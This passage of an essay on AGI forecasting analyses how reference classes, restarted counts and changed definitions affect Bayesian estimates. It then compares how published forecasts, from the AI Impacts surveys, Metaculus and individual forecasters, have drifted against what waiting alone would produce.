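A new reference class can be a real discovery. For example, someone might assemble good data on hard problems in computer science. Davidson uses this comparison only as an illustration, with invented numbers. He supposes that researchers solve a quarter of such problems within twenty years, which implies a first-trial probability of 1/61.

Suppose a forecaster has relied entirely on a start of 1/300. At the beginning of 2027, after seventy years without AGI, she gives it a 2.6% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. She then reads the new data and decides to give the class 30% of her weight. Its start of 1/61 gives a 7.1% chance on its own, so a simple weighted average, with 70% on her original estimate, is 4.0%.

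This average doesn't adjust the new class's weight for the failures so far. The new rule gave seventy failures a probability of only 46%, compared with 81% for the old one. If the class deserved a weight of 30% before any failures, its weight should now be 20%, and the chance by 2036 is 3.5%. Adding the class still raises her estimate by about a third, but she has now tested both rules against the same years.

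The correction would be wrong if she had already allowed for the failures when she chose 30%. She therefore has to specify whether her weight describes how good the comparison looked in 1956 or looks now, which people rarely do.

### Restarting the count

A forecaster can also decide that the early failures shouldn't count. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, became the dominant method in AI after 2012, and large language models came to prominence with GPT-3 in 2020. The forecaster might argue that earlier researchers were using methods that could never have worked, on computers that were far too small, so their failures are weak evidence about today's methods.

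Davidson's framework allows the reference classes to be revised in principle, because he defines the start date as a time before which failure tells us very little about the chance of success afterwards. But he bases his own late start date of 2000 on the price of brain-scale computing power, which doesn't depend on the failures.

There is some reason to count attempts at AGI from a later date. A language model can write, translate, program and answer questions after a single course of training, while most earlier systems could do only the task their designers had in mind. If AGI comes from scaling up language models, the rule-based programs of the 1970s were not early attempts at the same thing.

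But neural networks are nearly as old as the field, and researchers in earlier decades also believed they had found the right approach. Someone who started at 1/50 might have restarted in 1980 for expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, again in 2012 for deep learning and again at the end of 2020 for language models. Her estimated yearly chance would never have fallen below 1/82, or 1.2%. Without the restarts it would now be 1/120, or 0.8%. If she restarts whenever a new method appears, she can never become pessimistic, however long the field goes without success.

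The effect on the ten-year forecast is larger. For a forecaster who starts at 1/50 with one virtual success, the table gives the probability she assigns to AGI within ten years, at the beginning of 2021 and six years later, after six more failures.

| Failures counted | At the start of 2021 | At the start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All since 1956 | 10/123 = 8.1% | 10/129 = 7.8% |
| Only those after 2020 | 10/59 = 16.9% | 10/65 = 15.4% |

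If she keeps her rule, the six years lower her estimate of the chance of AGI in the next decade from 8.1% to 7.8%. If disappointment leads her to restart the count, her estimate rises from 8.1% to 15.4%. Yet under either rule, applied throughout, the six years lower the estimate. The rise comes entirely from discarding the 64 earlier failures, which she could have done in 2021.

### What the old failures say about the start date

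She might reply that the failures support a restart. If serious attempts began only in 2021, it is no surprise that nobody succeeded before then. Some of Davidson's figures seem to support her. He gives half the weight to a calendar-year rule starting at 1/300 and half to a rule based on research effort that grows by 21% a year. The research rule's weight drops from 50% to 38% when it counts from 1956, but only to 48% when it counts from 2000. The compute rule based on evolution starts later still, and its weight rises to 55%, which raises the combined chance by 2036 from 13% to 14%.

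The mathematics is sound, because a rule with a late start date gives AGI no chance of arriving before that date and so correctly predicts the earlier failures. But those failures can't show that 2021 is the right date. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the 64 years without AGI through 2020 favour a start in 2021 over a start in 1956 by 2.3 to 1. They favour a start in 2050 over 1956 by the same ratio, and the six failures since 2020 count against 2021 but not against 2050.

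A forecaster who had taken this possibility seriously in 1956 would have spread her probability across many start dates. Suppose she thought serious attempts were equally likely to begin in any of the next hundred years, with a first-trial probability of 1/50 whenever they did. At the start of 2027, she would give AGI an 8.3% chance of arriving within ten years, which is much closer to the 7.8% she would get from the unchanged rule than to the 15.4% she would get after a restart. She would also think it 41% likely that serious attempts had not yet begun.

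Evidence about the methods could justify a higher figure. If the abilities of language models convinced her that serious attempts had begun by now, but didn't show when, her estimate would rise to 11.8%. If she could also establish that they began in 2021, it would rise to 15.4%. Both increases come from evidence about AI systems that an isolated observer never sees.

She could also discount the old failures without discarding them, as Davidson does for ancient times. If each year before 2013 counts as a quarter of a trial, the 70 failures amount to 28, and her chance for the next ten years is 11.5%. This seems more sensible than a full restart for someone who thinks early AI research was mostly, but not entirely, a search in the wrong place.

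She should reconsider the first-trial probability too. She chose 1/50 by looking at how long whole fields took to reach their goals, including the years they spent on approaches that failed. If she restarts AI's count with its newest method, she should do the same for the comparison cases, for instance by timing powered flight from the first successful gliders rather than from the first people who strapped on wings. She should also include methods that looked promising and led nowhere. Otherwise she would compare AI's latest method, which may fail, only with methods chosen because they worked.

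### Changing the target

The definition of AGI can also change. Davidson thinks his approach would give different forecasts for a chess grandmaster program, AGI and superintelligence, because different reference classes would apply. But he admits that his judgements might not respond to small changes in the definition, so someone who slightly raises or lowers the standard may keep the same first-trial probability when it should change.

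A forecaster can have good reasons to change the target. In 1956, she might have taken world-class chess as the sign of human-level intelligence. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, she could reasonably have said that chess needed much less general ability than she had thought. But her chess forecast had come true, so she would need to record it as a success and make a separate forecast for the broader target, with a lower first-trial probability because that target is harder. Every year since 1956 counts as a failure for the broader target, including the years before she started forecasting it.

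A forecaster who switches to a weaker definition of AGI may raise her probability a great deal without having learned anything about AI. Any system that meets a strict definition also meets one that drops some of its conditions, so the weaker definition is at least as likely to be met by a given date. She can show the effect of the switch by continuing to publish the strict forecast beside the new one. This matters more now that some people say AGI has already arrived.

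### Old evidence and new ideas

New classes and new start dates raise a difficulty that philosophers of science have discussed for decades. Clark Glymour set it out in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a theory T after learning evidence E is

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

If everyone already knows evidence E, then P(E) and P(E | T) are both 1, and E can't change the probability of theory T. But scientists often count old evidence in favour of new theories. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. When Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounted for the difference, physicists took this as strong support for his theory.

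A forecaster who thinks of a new rule in 2027 is in the same position. She already knows about the seventy years without AGI, so conditioning on them again would change nothing, and the new rule would lose no weight because of them. A common remedy is to ask what probability she would have assigned to the evidence if she hadn't known it. This method cut the weight of the new class on hard computer science problems by a third. Daniel Garber suggested another remedy in 1983, in which scientists update on learning how the theory and the evidence are logically connected. The forecaster would learn that a starting probability of 1/61 makes seventy years without AGI somewhat surprising.

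Both remedies require some imagination. Nobody can say exactly what weight a person in 1956 would have given to an idea nobody had thought of yet, and a forecaster who knows the outcome will find it hard to ignore it. Restarts also deserve suspicion, because someone who picks the start date in 2027 can choose one that excuses whichever failures she likes. Einstein had no such freedom, since general relativity had no adjustable number that he could set to match Mercury's orbit.

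A forecaster can reserve some weight in advance for ideas she hasn't had. In *Scientific Inference* (1970), Abner Shimony proposed doing this with a "catch-all" hypothesis, which says only that none of the named theories is right. When a new theory appears, its weight comes from the catch-all, and the other theories keep theirs. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø reach a related conclusion in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), an economic theory in which people who become aware of new possibilities keep the same relative odds among the old ones. If a forecaster thought that one rule was twice as likely as another, adding a third gives her no reason to change that ratio.

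Neither proposal settles how much weight the new rule should get. The catch-all, "something I haven't thought of", also gives no definite probability to seventy years without AGI, so the forecaster can't tell whether the failures should have raised or lowered its weight. "AGI is impossible" is much easier to handle, but it can't replace the catch-all, because an idea nobody has had might also make AGI more likely.

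### Two tests for a revision

A useful test of a revision is whether the forecaster would also have made it if AGI had arrived. Suppose researchers had built AGI in 1990 with hand-written rules. Someone who now says that only the years after 2020 were real attempts would surely have counted this as a success for AI research and thought better of forecasts that counted from 1956. By conservation of expected evidence, if success in 1990 would have raised her confidence in a high yearly chance, failure in 1990 had to lower it at least a little, so she has to give the early years some weight as trials.

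A revision passes the test more easily if something other than disappointment prompted it. A historian who finds better data on how long technologies take to develop would have published them whether or not AGI had arrived, and the price of computing power in 2000 would have been the same either way. But a forecaster who moves her start date in the year her prediction expires should expect others to doubt her reasons.

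She should also check that the new model accounts for the old failures wherever they apply. With one virtual success, this is easy even after a restart. She can add the 64 earlier failures to the 50 and start at 1/114 in 2021 instead of 1/50. Her forecast is then the same as it would have been without the restart, 7.8% for the ten years from 2027. If she prefers to start at 1/50, she is claiming that those 64 years gave her no evidence, and she needs to defend that claim. Starting at 1/80 would count each of those years as a little less than half an ordinary trial.

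A forecaster can put the next restart on her list in advance. If she thinks in 2027 that language models may stall and that another method may replace them in the 2030s, she can immediately give some weight to rules that start counting in the 2030s. Those rules give AGI no chance of arriving before the new method appears, so including them lowers her forecast for the next few years. If those years pass without AGI, the rules will gain weight by an amount she can calculate in 2027.

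## How published forecasts have moved while the years passed

Many forecasters have published median dates more than once, so we can compare how their medians moved with how waiting alone would have moved them. Under a fixed forecast, the median's drift is never negative, and a drift of 3 requires the yearly chance of arrival to be three times as high now as at the median date. None of the forecasters discussed here calculated a drift, so the figures below are calculated from their published dates.

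### Public predictions from 1950 to 2012

The longest record is in Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, had searched literature published since 1950 and found 95 predictions of when AI would match human thinking. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date, taking the midpoint of any range. He also had to judge what phrases such as "within thirty years" meant.

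Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. A popular explanation is that a date this far off makes the predictor's work seem important but can't be proved wrong during her career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

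A cluster of predictions at twenty years would be better evidence of bias if it stayed twenty years ahead as the decades passed, giving the group a drift of 1. The cluster alone doesn't show bias, since some waiting time has to be the most common. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* offers a rough test. AI Impacts cut the list to 65 predictions, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person. The predicted waits were about as long before 2000 as after, and the correlation between the year of a prediction and the length of its wait was only 0.13. The median predicted date was 2024 in the earlier group and 2042 in the later one.

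That is close to a drift of 1, but it describes a changing group of people rather than one forecaster. Someone who becomes doubtful may stop making predictions and be replaced by a newcomer with a fresh twenty-year forecast. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer predictions tend to expect AI about a decade sooner than similar people who are surveyed. Most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which is too short a period to reveal a slow change. The six made before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which may mean that later forecasters had learned from the early failures.

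The paper's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and at least four other people were counted in both groups. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the error in a post with the same title and blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

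The predictions still clustered after the correction. Armstrong's new analysis, in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, found that 36% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among researchers working specifically on AGI and 27% among other AI researchers.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who published at leading machine-learning venues, rather than relying on people who volunteer a prediction. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than Davidson's definition of AGI.

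The survey questions have hardly changed. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the 2016 questions, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept nearly identical wording. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported all four median dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

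| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Median date from waiting alone | Drift since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | | |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2068 | −0.3 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2060 | −10 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2048 | −4 |

The fourth column is a rough calculation of where the previous survey's median would have moved if respondents had done nothing but rule out the years that had passed. It uses a lognormal curve fitted to the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published paper on that survey, gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so the curve has a sigma of about 1.45. The calculation assumes the same spread in the other years.

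On this assumption, six years of waiting should have moved the median seven years later between 2016 and 2022. It moved two years earlier instead, so other factors moved it about nine years earlier. Between the last two surveys, waiting moved the median about one year later, while everything else moved it six years earlier.

The surveys also differed in who answered. Only 45 of the roughly 740 people in the 2022 survey had taken part in 2016, and the 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two. For the latest survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got responses to about 10%. According to Portfolio, the people who ran it think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may also attract people who are optimistic about the field. A constant bias would shift every date without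 affecting the drift, but a change in the mix of respondents could move the median even if nobody changed their mind.

The median also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

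The wording of the question matters even more. The surveys also ask when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Like the first question, this one concerns feasibility, not adoption, so the two should have similar answers. In 2016 the median date for every occupation was 2138, which was 77 years later than for every task. By 2022 it was 2164, a drift of 4.3 years per year, while the date for every task had moved slightly earlier. Six years passing without such machines would explain about five of those 26 years if the answers were spread as widely as in 2023. Anyone relying on the occupation question would have concluded that researchers had become much more pessimistic.

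Since 2022, forecast dates have moved earlier under both wordings of the question, though the size of the shift is uncertain. The date for every occupation fell to 2116 in 2023 and to 2098 in 2024.

### Milestones that had already arrived

The surveys also asked about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts for 32 of them. The median change was a delay of three years over the six years, a drift of 0.5. He places this halfway between keeping the same date and "Platt's law", the observation that people always put transformative AI about thirty years away.

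The median change hides movement in both directions. Alexander counted five tasks as still undone even though the dates forecast for them in 2016 had arrived by 2022. Those forecasts had to move later, and they did so by four to six years. Forecasts for three of the hardest tasks moved much earlier, by 29 years for proving publishable theorems, 24 for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition and 14 for writing a bestselling novel. Respondents had clearly learned something about these tasks besides the fact that nobody had succeeded yet.

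The 2022 panel predicted later dates than the 2016 panel for some tasks that AI had already done. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading poker players, which the survey's judges counted as being good enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2016 panel had predicted that this would happen in 2019, but the 2022 panel predicted 2027. The predicted date for sorting unfamiliar objects into classes moved from about 2020 to 2025, although a system had done it in 2021.

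The respondents may have assumed that any task on the list must still be unsolved and that they had misunderstood the question. Alexander responds by citing five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey, though respondents had predicted they would take four to ten years. This shows that respondents were poor at foreseeing events that were close, but not that they had overlooked past ones. Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever year it is. A forecaster who did this would have a drift of 1, as would someone with a carefully considered constant yearly chance, so readers could not tell from the dates alone which method she had used.

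### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has run two popular questions about general AI since about 2020. As Alexander describes them, the easier one requires a system that can pass the SAT university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires a system that can answer expert questions on any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. For either question, the same system must also explain its choices to judges and pass a Turing test, in which judges talk with it and try to tell it from a person.

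The median forecast for the easier question moved a long way in its early years for reasons other than waiting. It started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Forecasters then moved it about 15 years later, "for approximately no reason" in Alexander's view, before cutting it sharply around April 2022. The 15-year rise took less than two years, so the median drifted later by more than 7 years per year. Waiting alone would justify that only if AGI had been seven times as likely to arrive in 2021 as in the mid-2030s.

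Many commenters attributed the 2022 drop to PaLM, a large Google language model. PaLM used the same kind of method as GPT-3 with more computing power, and its results confirmed that performance kept improving with scale. One forecaster said such results were predictable but still removed uncertainty. Another, ranked in the site's top 100, thought the earlier dates had been "wildly out of line" with progress, which would make the drop partly a late correction.

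| Metaculus question | Median in August 2025 | Median in July 2026 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" (the easier one) | April 2027 | August 2028 | 1.5 |
| "First general AI system" (the harder one) | July 2032 | October 2032 | 0.3 |

About 1,800 people had forecast on the easier question by July 2026, and about 1,900 on the harder one.

Waiting alone could have produced both of these changes. In August 2025 the median for weakly general AI was 20 months away. If the monthly chance of arrival were constant, the median in July 2026 would still have been 20 months away, in March 2028. If the chance declined as in the earlier 40/(40 + t) forecast, rescaled to a 20-month median, the median would have moved to February 2029. The actual median, August 2028, lies between these two dates. The harder question's drift of 0.3 is consistent with a forecast in which the yearly chance of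 arrival more than triples by 2032. It is also consistent with waiting having pushed the median back further and good news having partly offset that.

The easier question may no longer measure ability, because it resolves only when one system meets every criterion and somebody checks. It can therefore stay open after AI systems have mastered the individual tasks. In 2022, the same top-100 forecaster was already more concerned about whether any AI would take all the tests than about whether one could pass them. If others now share that concern, part of the 16-month delay reflects doubts about whether anyone will run the tests. The Lego requirement makes the harder question depend partly on robotics, which a definition limited to cognitive tasks would exclude.

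Some evidence suggests that Metaculus forecasters do better than a mechanical rule. Alexander reports that the forecaster Vasco Grilo compared their predictions with Laplace's rule of succession on 1,373 yes-or-no questions. The Metaculus forecasters were clearly more accurate, but their advantage was smaller on the 56 AI questions, with a score difference of 0.88 against 1.25 overall. The questions had already resolved, so the comparison provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of AGI decades ahead.

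### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Following the same person's forecasts over time avoids the problem of changing respondents, and some forecasters explain their revisions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and Eli Lifland are at the AI Futures Project and helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically. They now use "AGI" to mean AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

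| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

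The oldest entries are approximate. Kokotajlo gave a 30% and then a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the entries of 2070 and 2050 are later guesses at what he meant. His November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

Kokotajlo's median moved about 43 years earlier between 2018 and the end of 2022, a drift of roughly −10. Lifland's drift from 2021 to April 2025 was about −8. In July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress" on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. His later reasons for shortening his timeline included GPT-4, high scores on a test of AI research tasks and the results of his own timeline models. He also thought he had moved to 2035 in mid-2024 partly because he spent time with people who had shorter timelines.

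Kokotajlo's median then stayed at 2027 for two years. The median of a fixed forecast can stay in place like this if the forecast gives almost no chance of AGI in those years. In 2025 his median moved about three and a half years later. Lifland's moved by the same amount in the nine months after April 2025, a rate of almost five years per calendar year.

Waiting is unlikely to explain most of this. Waiting alone would produce a drift of 3.5 only if Kokotajlo had thought AGI more than three times as likely to arrive in 2025 as around the date of his median. But when he and Lifland published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, so the chance they gave each year was still rising.

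Kokotajlo and Lifland attributed their changes to forecasting models and the pace of progress. In February 2025 Kokotajlo said he had changed his forecast because of a model by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, but he suspected that an apparent slowdown in gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, had shaped his intuitions. By November he thought events were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. Lifland attributed his July change to corrections in his timeline model and to evidence of "downlift", in which AI tools slow programmers down. His November change followed early results from the AI Futures Model.

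Some newspapers overstated the shift by comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median or with the new model's output. Lifland's median was already 2031 in April 2025. Comparing 2027 with his January 2026 median gives a delay of eight years, but his median had moved by less than four.

The group has since moved back toward earlier dates. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a timelines update subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration caused by AI improving AI, so the subtitle does not give a new median for AGI. But a return to 2027 after another year without AGI must come from new evidence or a revised model.

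### Barnett's reasons for moving earlier

Matthew Barnett described a single revision more fully. In 2022 he offered bets against people with short timelines. That December, in *Updating my AI timelines*, he announced a median of about 2047 for transformative AI, which he defined as the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or an event of similar importance. He did not state his previous median, so we can't calculate how far his forecast moved.

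He gave six main reasons. Using language models had persuaded him that long chains of reasoning were less of an obstacle than he had believed. He had built a model that gave a median of 2037. He had thought more about AI speeding up AI research. He had concluded that he had underestimated the benefits of scale and companies' willingness to spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training. He now expected regulation to delay transformative AI by three to ten years instead of twenty. Finally, almost everyone else was moving towards shorter timelines.

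Non-arrival is not among the listed reasons, and one of those reasons did not depend on new capabilities. Barnett said that his change of mind about language models reflected his own earlier ignorance, not a major advance in the latest model. A median can therefore move a long way in a year because of things the forecaster could have learned before the year began.

His last reason is also a reason to doubt that these forecasts are independent evidence. Barnett allowed for a bandwagon effect and still changed his forecast substantially. Lifland was influenced by the people around him, and Kokotajlo was influenced by Lifland's model. If they adjust towards one another, several medians moving together may provide little more information than one moving alone.

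### Separating the effect of waiting

None of these forecasters reports how much of a revision came from non-arrival. The omission matters less when a median moves earlier, as it did in the surveys between 2016 and 2022, because non-arrival can only push a median later. Other factors must then have moved the median earlier by more than the net change.

A later median is harder to interpret, because forecasters may move their dates after disappointing progress or simply because the dates they predicted have passed. In the LessWrong thread *Has anyone increased their AGI timelines?*, one person had founded a company in 2016 to build safe AGI before 2030, then closed it after deciding that AGI was much further away. Others mentioned the difficulty of self-driving cars and the shortage of new basic methods. But one reply pointed out that most people who had predicted AGI before 2022 must since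 have moved their dates later, regardless of how they judged progress.

Another commenter tried to learn from his own revisions. In 2015 he had expected AGI in 2025, and his latest median was around 2030. Assuming that each future delay would be half the last, he predicted that he would say 2032.5 in 2029 and 2033.75 in 2032. He then gave his current median as "2030 or perhaps 2034". Moving to the later date is justified if his past delays show that he tends to be too optimistic, but not merely because he expects to give a later date if AGI still hasn't arrived.

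A forecast can move earlier or later because the question changed. Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra's median moved from 2052 to 2040, a drift of −6. Alexander notes that one of her reasons was a lower bar for what counts as transformative AI. That part of the change was not evidence about when the original target would be met.

A forecaster could separate these effects by publishing a full probability distribution each time instead of only a median. A year later, she would condition that distribution on non-arrival and report the resulting median for the same definition. She would then add the year's evidence and report the median again, with the effect of any change of definition reported separately. If Lifland had done this in January 2026, readers could have seen how much of his three-and-a-half-year shift came from non-arrival alone.
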